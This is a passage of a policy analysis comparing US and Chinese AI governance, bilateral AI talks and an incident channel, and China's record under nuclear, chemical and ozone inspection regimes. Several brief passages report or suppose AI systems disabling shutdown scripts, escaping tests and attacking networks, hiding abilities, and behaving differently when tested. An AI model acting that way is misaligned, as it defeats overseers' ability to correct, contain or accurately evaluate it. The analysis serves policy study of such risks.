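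The states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including theft of a model's weights and events involving loss of control. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers about 72 hours to report. American state legislators are thus willing to impose duties aimed at catastrophic risks, whereas no Chinese rule in force seems to do so for loss of control. But they passed these laws while the federal government was trying to limit state regulation. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law, though that law concerns algorithmic discrimination rather than catastrophic risk.

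Companies mostly praised the June order. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each called it an important step and that Google agreed. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it, but had criticisms. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic went much further than the government by calling for a global slowdown. Seventeen days later he signed the White House accord, whose four layers do not include a slowdown. He may still have wanted stronger rules and accepted weaker ones because nothing else was on offer.

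### The two governments side by side

The table compares the national governments and leaves out state laws and company policies. Each cell is based on one dated document or statement, so it is better evidence of a government's formal position than of its officials' private views.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of loss of control | Partial. In the accord of 29 September 2026, companies promise to monitor alignment and prevent unintended hacking. | Explicit. TC260's framework of 14 September 2026 describes models that disable shutdown scripts. |
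| Recognition of misuse | Yes. The order of 2 June 2026 makes AI-assisted hacking a priority for prosecutors. | Yes. Ma's UN speech of 24 September 2025 covers terrorist and criminal misuse. |
| Binding domestic duties on frontier developers | No general federal duty. The order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework. | Yes, mostly on content. The measure of August 2023 requires review before a public launch. |
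| Government testing of models | Voluntary, before release. CAISI signed its latest agreements in May 2026. | Compulsory for public chatbots, mostly on content, under TC260's test document of February 2024. |
| Support for UN processes | Weak. US remarks at the Global Dialogue in July 2026 stressed adoption and growth. | Strong in words. Ma's speech of 24 September 2025 backs a central UN role. |
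| Support for a body with inspection powers | Opposed. Kratsios rejected "centralized control" by international bodies on 24 September 2025. | Not stated. The Initiative of 18 October 2023 supports talks about an institution but does not mention inspection. |
| Support for slowing development | Opposed. Trump said on 19 November 2026 that he would not allow anything to "stifle" AI. | No sign of it. A Foreign Ministry spokesman answered Amodei's call on 14 September 2026 by complaining of "fearmongering". |

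Chinese regulators and their advisers have described loss of control in more detail than the White House has, and Xi has warned about it himself. TC260 had already published two editions of its framework when Kratsios dismissed existential risk in September 2025. The comparison in the first row is hard to reconcile with the occasional claim that Washington takes catastrophic risk seriously and Beijing does not.

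The row on testing provides the best evidence for the claim. CAISI tests how well models can attack computer systems, while China's compulsory tests mostly cover content. American officials have therefore learned more about dangerous capabilities, even though they have published less about loss of control. Developers consented to the American tests and could withdraw that consent. Neither government makes developers pass a test for catastrophic risk before using a model internally.

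The claim probably appeals to people largely because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish far more about catastrophic risk than their Chinese competitors do, which makes it easy to assume that the US government shares their concern. The GCSP article makes the opposite mistake when it says the two powers are converging in their concerns about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. They do name many of the same dangers, but the article counts Shanghai AI Lab's framework as a requirement to test models before release, when the leading Chinese companies don't have to follow it.

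A second common claim, that Beijing favours global oversight and only Washington blocks it, is partly right. Washington has openly and repeatedly rejected international authority over AI, and an effective oversight body is hard to imagine while the country with most of the computing power refuses to join. China's support for the UN is also more than a reaction to Trump, since Xi proposed talks on an international institution in 2023, when Biden was president and the US was promoting global governance too.

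But the UN processes that China supports have no power to inspect anyone. The US has rejected inspections, and China has not stated a position. It has not had to, because it has not received a serious proposal for inspectors that the US also supported. If the US changed its mind, an American negotiator could not learn from the Chinese documents whether inspectors could enter a data centre in Hangzhou.

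The last row is further evidence against blaming Washington alone. Neither government has asked its developers to slow down, and both want to lead. The Daily Jagran (2026) quotes Xi describing AI development as a "symphony of international cooperation". He wants developing countries to use open-source AI and build up their own abilities. Such wider access is compatible with safety rules but not with a general slowdown.

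## What have Washington and Beijing agreed with each other?

Washington rejects global rules for AI and Beijing prefers to discuss them at the United Nations, but the two governments have dealt with each other directly since 2024. By late November 2026 they had affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, started a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither had publicly accepted a limit on its own developers or given the other a way to check those developers.

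### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The US and Chinese foreign ministers agreed on 26 April 2024 to begin government talks on AI, and officials held the only meeting in Geneva on 14 May. China's Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation, and the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, according to *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話* (2026) in World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the US.

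Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement. The talks may well have helped, although the two leaders' advisers had other ways to negotiate it.

The promise was fairly easy to make, because no nuclear-armed government has said that it wants a machine to decide on a launch, and neither country can inspect the other's command system to check compliance. The statement also does not rule out AI that detects incoming missiles or recommends a response, and a false alarm from such a system could mislead the person who decides. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's security institute, CISS, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic.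 He wants the two countries to agree on red lines and on detailed ways to assess the risk. In December 2025 China abstained on a broader UN resolution about human control of these systems, and the US voted against it, so the Lima statement was probably close to the most that both would accept.

Formal talks on AI risk then lapsed for two years. The US presidency changed hands during that gap, so it would be unfair to blame Beijing alone. World Journal reports that Trump and Xi named AI as a promising field for cooperation when they met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official talks to resume. In February, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference.

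### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that he and Xi had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. The ministry didn't give an agenda or a date for the dialogue.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements, and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for a "race to the top" on safety and for the two sides to "check brakes before setting off". Xie's phrases could cover how models behave as well as who can get them. Bessent's aim would also demand more of China, because its leading developers let anyone,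 including terrorists and criminals, download their models.

In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington advertised deals and Beijing advertised a doctrine. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, sociologist Junmin Wang called the meeting almost unfruitful on science and technology. For AI, that was a reasonable verdict at the time. Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen.

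Reports that the two countries agreed a preliminary AI safety framework in Geneva in mid-2026 remain unconfirmed and are hard to reconcile with other evidence. On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the September meeting would be the first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump. China's Commerce Ministry later counted that meeting as the first session. The reports of a Geneva agreement may have originated from both countries' attendance at the UN's Global Dialogue there in early July.

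### Two texts from one summit

In the summer, Asia Times (2026) found Chinese state media and commentators suspicious of the coming talks. They thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and expected it to tighten its technology controls anyway.

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September and again in Washington on 23 September. *美中經貿磋商達多項共識 就AI首次對話*, also in World Journal, calls this the eighth round of their trade talks, with AI, tariffs and an extension of the trade truce on the agenda. The Commerce Ministry said Bessent and He would lead the AI dialogue within the trade consultations and had already held the first session (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

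This arrangement gives the dialogue a more powerful Chinese leader than the 2024 talks seem to have had, since He Lifeng sits on the Politburo. But it also ties AI to trade, so a dispute over tariffs could stop the AI talks even if both governments still wanted them. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

The day after the New York meeting, Bessent said he wanted the two sides to agree on which AI dangers matter most, and gave "uncontrollable agents" and non-state actors as examples, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. He had talked in May about keeping models away from non-state actors, and by September he had added loss of control. He also blamed OpenAI's management for its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

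Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. The White House published its account late that night as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the lines on AI, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints most of the document. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) gives China's list of eight points.

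| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China-US artificial intelligence dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreement to set up a channel for "SI incidents" | Agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents |
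| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention |
| Nuclear arms control | Trump argued for talks between the US, Russia and China | No mention |
| Military contacts | No confirmation | The armed forces will soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication |

The two texts differ on AI in almost nothing but the name. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake, and he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the alternative. Beijing didn't confirm this. In what reads like a polite refusal, its Foreign Ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept the ordinary Chinese term for AI in its own text.

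The difference doesn't matter much while Washington uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but it could matter once officials have to decide whether an event counts as an incident. If criminals used a cheap open-weight model to shut down a port, everyone would call that an AI incident, but an official who wanted to avoid discussing it could argue that no super intelligence was involved.

The difference between "established" and "agreed to establish" probably reflects drafting habits, since China's Commerce Ministry also considered the dialogue to have begun. The last two rows are more informative. Xi probably didn't accept Trump's proposal for three-way arms control talks, because China would have had a reason to list it if he had.

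The planned military memorandum concerns encounters at sea and in the air, such as those near Taiwan, and there is no sign that it covers AI. According to World Journal's *北京稱中美將簽軍事備忘錄 沒說是否建立新熱線 華府未證實*, Washington hadn't confirmed the memorandum, and Beijing didn't say whether it would create a new hotline.

Neither text requires anyone to build AI more slowly or more safely. Xie had recommended checking the brakes on AI, but Trump said after the summit that the US would not put any brakes on it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

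### What the incident channel is

The incident channel is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed on, but few details are public. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would trigger the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, neither government had clarified either point. Bessent had said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel was not yet working in mid-November, and neither government has reported using it.

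Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. That seems to overstate what it is, since it has no known operator, but the two countries do need a hotline. If AI agents from an American laboratory escaped a test and broke into a hospital network in Shanghai, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American systems and might well suspect the US government. A quick call from Washington, with an explanation and technical details, could prevent retaliation. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, has warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

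The call would depend on Washington knowing what had happened, and no general federal rule requires American developers to disclose such events. Beijing does require reports of serious incidents, so it might know more about its own laboratories, but it might also be less willing to share what it knows. A Chinese official who reported that a Chinese model had escaped would give Washington an argument for tighter controls, and an American official would similarly worry about embarrassing an American company.

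 The channel would therefore probably be most useful for incidents that the other side would discover anyway.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Ahead of the third summit, Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

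Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. According to Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The Chinese account includes a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither it nor the reports based on it mention an agreement about military decisions. A day later the US had apparently not published its own account, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

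The claim about military decisions comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the agreement was a major achievement of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human.

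A rule about any military decision would cover a ship's defence system that shoots down a missile before a sailor can react. If the rule covered only major operations, it would apply to almost nothing that armed forces do automatically today, because a general or a president already orders an invasion or a bombing campaign.

Xi may have agreed to something like the narrower version. That would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to large conventional operations and fit China's long-standing view that only the most extreme autonomous weapons are unacceptable. But Xi may instead have repeated his usual line about human control, and Bessent may have taken it as a military promise. Until the two governments publish the same wording, the Lima statement remains their only confirmed agreement on human control of weapons.

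It is also unclear whether the second session of the AI dialogue, which the Commerce Ministry had promised before the end of November, took place. The Korea Times took the White House's phrase "next exchange" to mean the leaders' meeting. If so, the session may have consisted only of an hour in which the leaders also discussed Taiwan, Iran and farm exports. The reports from Shenzhen don't mention a separate meeting of specialists or an exchange of testing methods.

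Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The main unresolved issues are the tariff cuts and the truce, and neither government appears to have announced anything about AI for that meeting. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that farm trade was easier to advance than AI, and that both sides might want to start with something easy.

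### The terms Chinese experts set

Around the time of the May summit, several Chinese experts published their conditions for the talks, which Concordia AI translated and summarised. The experts don't speak for the government, but they take part in the debate that officials follow.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set out the fullest list, beginning with reciprocity. She proposed that the two countries exchange information about incidents, methods for evaluating and attacking their own models, and ways to detect deepfakes. But she wrote that China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US".

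Reciprocity would be hard to achieve. American officials can download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 and test it on their own computers without permission. Chinese officials can't do the same with the best American models, because their developers keep the weights secret. The two countries could exchange test methods on equal terms, but if they exchanged test results, the US would have to share more than it does now.

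Cai also wants a narrow scope. The topics she considers suitable include cyberattacks, fraud, autonomous systems that escape control, the protection of critical infrastructure and red lines for AI in nuclear command. She doesn't want safety to become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or the movement of scientists. Xiao agrees about the scope and calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation, exercises in which both countries rehearse an AI emergency, and work on a shared vocabulary. The argument over "super intelligence" makes a shared vocabulary look more useful than it might have in May.

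Cai's remaining condition is that AI governance must include developing countries and not become a closed club of a few technological powers. Other Chinese experts are more comfortable with China and the US leading. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and influential foreign policy think tank, argued that only these two countries have the capacity and resources to lead the world towards an effective framework. The two positions are compatible if Washington and Beijing start a framework that other countries can join, although developing countries such as Kenya or Indonesia might see little difference between joining late and being left out.

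The September agreement meets the first two conditions quite well, because it treats the two countries as equals and covers little beyond an exchange of views and a warning channel. It gives no role to anyone else.

### The dispute over good faith

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicts that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith and urges the US to rely on maximum pressure through export controls. Some of the record supports him. The Geneva talks had only one session. The new dialogue is part of a trade negotiation, which gives China an incentive to ask for something in return for cooperating on safety. And because TC260 counts foreign export controls as an AI risk, Chinese negotiators can readily turn a discussion about losing control of AI models into one about chips.

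MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, propose talks that would require much less trust because the two sides would only exchange technical practices. If Chinese testers describe a good method for catching a model that hides its abilities, American testers can test the method themselves, whatever China's motives for sharing it. If China acted in bad faith, the US would waste some time and might reveal some of its methods, but it wouldn't be bound by a promise that China was breaking.

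Matt Sheehan's work at the Carnegie Endowment gives reason to doubt the prediction. He has traced how concern about AI safety grew among Chinese experts and officials, and his map of the bureaucracy shows how much depends on who attends talks. A diplomat whose job is to defend China's position will behave differently from an engineer who has watched a model cheat on a test, and neither can make commitments on behalf of China's leaders.

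Neither argument settles the matter, because the US hasn't yet asked China to give up anything important. A government acting in bad faith could agree to exchange views and set up a channel as easily as one that was sincerely worried. McGuire's warning applies more strongly to a deal that limited what developers could train, because secret cheating could then bring a large advantage. Such a deal would need verification. For the current talks, the Brookings approach seems better, and the US can pursue it without deciding whether McGuire is right about Beijing's intentions.

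China could also accuse the US of bad faith. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Chinese commentators who had predicted in July that Washington would hold talks while tightening restrictions could see this as confirmation. Xi still attended the meeting and asked for more coordination on AI safety. He may have been protecting the trade truce, but he didn't publicly make AI talks conditional on access to chips.

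### From two countries to many

On 28 September a foreign journalist asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the new mechanism, saying it looked more like the American idea than the Chinese one. The journalist said China had long wanted a comprehensive, multilateral approach to AI, with ethical rules and human control, while the US wanted a limited one that covered only safety and warnings between particular parties. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, didn't dispute this description. He replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the US, according to *中國外交部：願同美方通過人工智能政府間對話等渠道保持溝通* from the Hong Kong news agency ET Net.

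China accepted a narrow arrangement with the United States without getting any of the wider institutions it asks for elsewhere. This suggests that China is willing to work on AI risk outside the UN, even though it prefers the UN. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants an international oversight body, because such a body would probably have to begin with an understanding between these two governments.

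Bilateral talks require much less of China than membership of an oversight body would. In the talks, China has equal standing with the US, can't be outvoted, and can stop attending whenever it likes. An oversight body would have its own staff and rules, and other members could press for an inspection that Beijing didn't want. China might gain allies there among developing countries, but it could no longer settle everything with the US alone.

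Sun has suggested extending the bilateral understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, then bringing it into the UN. American and Chinese specialists could likewise agree on a test method and offer it to other countries. Chinese officials would have little reason to object on principle. China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* reports that the ministry's spokeswoman Mao Ning again criticised closed and exclusive groups in AI when a reporter asked on 16 November about the supply-chain accord between the US and nine partners. A US-China arrangement that stayed closed could face the same criticism.

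For now, Washington may be the greater obstacle to an international oversight body. It has agreed to talk to Beijing partly because doing so doesn't require it to accept any global authority.

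## How has China behaved under other international inspection regimes?

Foreign inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants since the late 1990s, and some of China's civilian nuclear sites for longer. China has mostly accepted checks on civilian industry when other countries accept the same ones, but has refused those that involve its armed forces, its territorial claims or a disaster for which the state might be blamed.

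### Nuclear safeguards

China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1984, eight years before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reports that China's delegate unexpectedly offered at the agency's 1985 conference to place some civilian installations under safeguards, the checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. China was then the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers with no civilian facility under safeguards. Its safeguards agreement came into force in September 1989, according to the IAEA.

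The treaty doesn't require those five powers (the US, Russia, Britain, France and China) to accept full safeguards. They volunteer some civilian facilities, and the IAEA chooses among these. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA concluded that material in "selected facilities" in the five countries had stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn as their agreements allow. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* adds that the agency doesn't publish the number of inspections in these countries, so it is hard to judge how closely the agency monitors China.

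China was quicker than the US to bring into force the Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency more information and wider access. China signed in December 1998 and brought the protocol into force in March 2002, the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to do so, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The US signed six months before China but didn't bring its protocol into force until 2009. However, China's version mainly covers its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons, while the American version covers much more but lets Washington exclude anything it considers important to national security.

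China gained a seat on the IAEA's board and became a more acceptable customer for foreign nuclear technology. It gave up little in return, because safeguards did not cover its weapons programme.

In *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports verification of disarmament in principle, but only as part of a specific treaty, and opposes a single template for all cases. It wants transparency to be gradual and voluntary, and warns that disclosing sensitive information can undermine stability. China has never let foreigners inspect its nuclear forces. The US and Russia inspected each other's until 2020 under the New START treaty, so Washington has accepted much more intrusive nuclear inspections than Beijing has.

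### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is better evidence of how China treats inspectors, because its rules are the same for every member and reach deep into commercial industry. China ratified it on 25 April 1997, the same day as the US. Members must declare their past weapons programmes and the plants that handle certain chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check these declarations. According to NTI's *China Chemical Overview*, China declared that it had once run a small offensive programme and had since dismantled it.

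China had received 710 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by March 2025, about 25 a year, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). In 2016, China declared 1,347 facilities, 26 percent of the world total, and received 38 inspections, according to the Chinese government's report for that year, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*. Ten of the inspections concerned chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War. The other 28 were at industrial facilities, equal to about 2 percent of those declared.

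Many of the 710 visits checked on Japan's clean-up, so the total somewhat overstates how much outsiders have checked on China. The clean-up is also one of the main benefits China gets from the convention, which obliges Japan to destroy these weapons under international supervision. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says they have been found at more than 120 locations.

The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, even one that hasn't been declared, but no member did so in the convention's first quarter-century. American officials have questioned some Chinese research on toxins and drugs that could have military uses, but they haven't requested a challenge inspection. We therefore know that China tolerates routine inspections of sites it has declared, but we don't know how it would respond to an inspection of an undeclared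 site.

The US record on inspections is mixed too. A 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. If China had passed the same law, Americans would probably cite it as proof that China can't be trusted with any inspection regime.

China also built an administration to deal with the inspectors. An office in the industry ministry, the MIIT, coordinates China's work under the convention. China could presumably create a similar office for AI inspectors after signing a treaty that required one.

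### The test ban

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 and still hasn't ratified it. The US signed on the same day and hasn't ratified it either, and its Senate voted against ratification in 1999. The treaty can't enter into force until both of them and several other countries ratify it. Until then, nobody can send inspectors to the site of a suspected explosion under its provision for doing so.

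The treaty's monitoring system operates anyway, checking the ground and air for signs of explosions and sampling the air for radioactive particles. China agreed to host 11 stations and a laboratory. In its 2026 report, China says it has finished all of them except one station in Beijing, for which it is still choosing a site. It lists six stations as certified by the treaty organisation, the latest in August 2025. China also says it has been the second-largest contributor to the organisation's budget since 2020 and has kept to its moratorium on tests. American officials have accused it of conducting very small secret tests, which it denies.

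Thirty years after signing, the ministry describes "significant progress" in preparing to carry out the treaty at home but gives no date for ratification. China is probably waiting for the US to ratify. It has paid for instruments on its own soil that could help to catch it cheating, but has avoided the legal duty to let inspectors in. This arrangement places little burden on China and protects its reputation better than open refusal would.

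### The CFC-11 case

CFC-11, a gas once widely used in refrigeration and insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required developing countries to stop producing it by 2010. China joined the protocol in June 1991. UNEP's *Decision XVII/30*, from 2005, records that the protocol's fund, which richer countries finance, had approved more than $623 million to help China comply.

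The Montreal Protocol has no permanent inspectors, so it relies on governments to report their own production to a secretariat. By the 2010s they were reporting almost no CFC-11. The gas's concentration in the atmosphere should have been falling faster after 2010, but measurements by two scientific networks at 13 remote sites around the world showed it falling more slowly from about 2013. In May 2018 scientists estimated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes and that the source was probably in East Asia.

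The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, then bought chemicals from Chinese suppliers online and had them tested. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) reports that the EIA found foam makers using the banned gas CFC-11, hidden in ready-mixed ingredients. Stricter building standards and the phase-out of a legal substitute had raised the substitute's price, which probably made CFC-11 attractive again.

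Scientists located the source from outside China, using wind models and pollution measurements from island stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Rigby and colleagues' *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

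Beijing's first reaction was hostile. At a meeting of the protocol's members in July 2018, its delegation attacked the EIA's report as "baseless accusations" that relied on illegal methods. It was more respectful towards the atmospheric scientists, but suggested they could warn governments informally before publishing. Japan pointed out at the same meeting that it might be hard to keep up payments to the fund if illegal production continued in countries the fund supported.

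By November, however, China had admitted that its monitoring system for such gases was "extremely weak". It reported inspecting 1,172 companies between August and October. UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) says that officials fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, or about $200,000. They demolished two secret factories in July 2018, one behind a seafood workshop, and destroyed a third in May 2019. China then inspected another 656 companies, put supervisors in every plant that produced the main raw material as a by-product, and approved rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for informants. It also invited the EIA, which it had denounced only months earlier, to Beijing for talks about enforcement.

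The government still disputed the scale of the problem. *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) quotes a Chinese statement that welcomed long-term monitoring by foreign scientists but found "great uncertainty" in their estimates of the amount and source of the gas. The statement also cited an industry calculation that any marked use of CFC-11 in China was "impossible".

Later measurements suggest otherwise. The figures below come from *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) by NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere.

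| Period | Global emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012, before the rise | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017, during the rise (global figure may include 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019, after the crackdown | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Emissions from eastern China roughly doubled and then fell below their earlier level. That fall accounts for about 60 percent of the global decline, with a wide margin of error. Nobody has identified where the rest of the decline occurred, because large parts of the world have no suitable monitoring stations.

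This is a success for outside monitoring and, in the end, for Chinese enforcement, but the official account leaves a lot unexplained. Clare Perry of the EIA told the trade news site Cooling Post that three small factories couldn't explain production that the protocol's own experts estimated at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. Officials seized about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 at those sites. Evidence from related gases suggests that production was already falling during 2017 and 2018, so some producers may have stopped before the national campaign began. Either the inspectors never found the main producers, or somebody closed them without telling the other members.

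The other members never formally held China responsible or punished it. Yang thinks China's energetic response helped it avoid this, and also credits China with lasting reforms, including much higher penalties in 2024. China has become an obvious suspect when other banned emissions appear, as happened with HFC-23 from 2022. By contrast, new readings from three stations inside China indicate that emissions of CFC-12, another old refrigerant, fell by about 72 percent between 2016 and 2024. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* that atmospheric measurements for the country had been notably lacking after 2020.

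### When China refused

In July 2016 an international tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources in most of the South China Sea. The Philippines had brought the case under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China ratified in 1996. China had refused to take part, and called the ruling null and void. It argued that the dispute was about sovereignty over islands, which the convention doesn't cover, that it had opted out of compulsory rulings on sea boundaries in 2006, and that the two countries had agreed to negotiate. The tribunal had considered these objections and decided that it could hear most of the case.

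The case matters for an AI body that could issue binding decisions, although it involved no inspectors. China joined the treaty, then rejected a judgment under it on a matter it considered vital. The US is in a weak position to complain, because it has never ratified the treaty, and in the 1980s it rejected the International Court of Justice's ruling that it had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua.

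The World Health Organization's inquiry into the origin of Covid-19 is a closer parallel. The WHO can't enter a country without permission, and its international team reached Wuhan only in January 2021, about a year after the outbreak began. Some members said Chinese officials had given them summaries instead of the raw records of the earliest known patients. Beijing cited patients' privacy. When the WHO proposed a second phase that July, including audits of laboratories in Wuhan, a Chinese deputy health minister rejected the plan as disrespectful of common sense and science. China said the joint team had already judged a laboratory leak extremely unlikely, and that the search should move to other countries. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that China still hadn't supplied much of the information it requested.

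This case is a worrying precedent for investigating AI accidents. China eventually opened up about CFC-11, when it could blame small illegal factories and foreigners could measure the gas from Korea whatever Beijing said. In Wuhan, the blame might have fallen on the state, and the evidence was in Chinese hospitals and laboratories. If a model escaped from a leading Chinese developer, the situation would probably be more like Wuhan. The US hasn't set a much better example, since it left the WHO in January 2026.

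In July 2024 China suspended its talks with the US on arms control and non-proliferation, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The only session, in November 2023, hadn't led to any inspections, but the suspension shows that Beijing will stop work on a shared danger because of an unrelated dispute. China didn't end all cooperation, since Xi still agreed to the Lima statement with Biden four months later.

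China refuses three-way nuclear negotiations with the US and Russia for a separate reason. In its 2026 report, China called the idea "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" because its arsenal is far smaller than theirs, and said the countries with the most weapons should reduce them first. Beijing could easily make the same argument about AI, where the US has far more computing power. The argument would be stronger against a limit on computing power than against a shared safety test.

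### How far the precedents apply to AI

The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the most useful precedent. Like AI, chemicals have many peaceful uses and a few terrible ones, and businesses run most of the plants that make them. China required those businesses to declare what they were doing and admit inspectors, and it could require the same of AI developers. Private ownership may be a bigger obstacle in the US, where the law implementing the convention requires a warrant if a company refuses to let inspectors in.

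An AI company has more to lose from an inspection than a chemical company does. A chemical inspector can look for a banned substance without learning a firm's most valuable recipe, but someone who examines an unreleased AI model may get close to its trained parameters, which could be worth more than everything else the company owns. China objects to disclosing sensitive information even about weapons it is known to have, so it would probably object to these inspections too, and OpenAI might well do the same.

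Copying is a harder problem, because an inspector who deletes a dangerous model can't know whether an engineer has a copy on a drive at home. When Chinese officials found 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11 in a Henan factory, they could destroy the gas and dismantle the equipment. The older regimes work by tracking physical material, so they suit the large data centres that train models much better than the finished models.

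Those regimes also rely on measurable quantities. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and the Montreal Protocol sets limits in tonnes. AI has no agreed unit. Governments have used the amount of computing that goes into training a model as a substitute, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Measuring dangerous abilities directly would be better, but some models behave differently when they detect a test. Two governments that agreed on a limit could therefore disagree in good faith about whether a company had crossed it, and that uncertainty would make it easier for a government to cheat.

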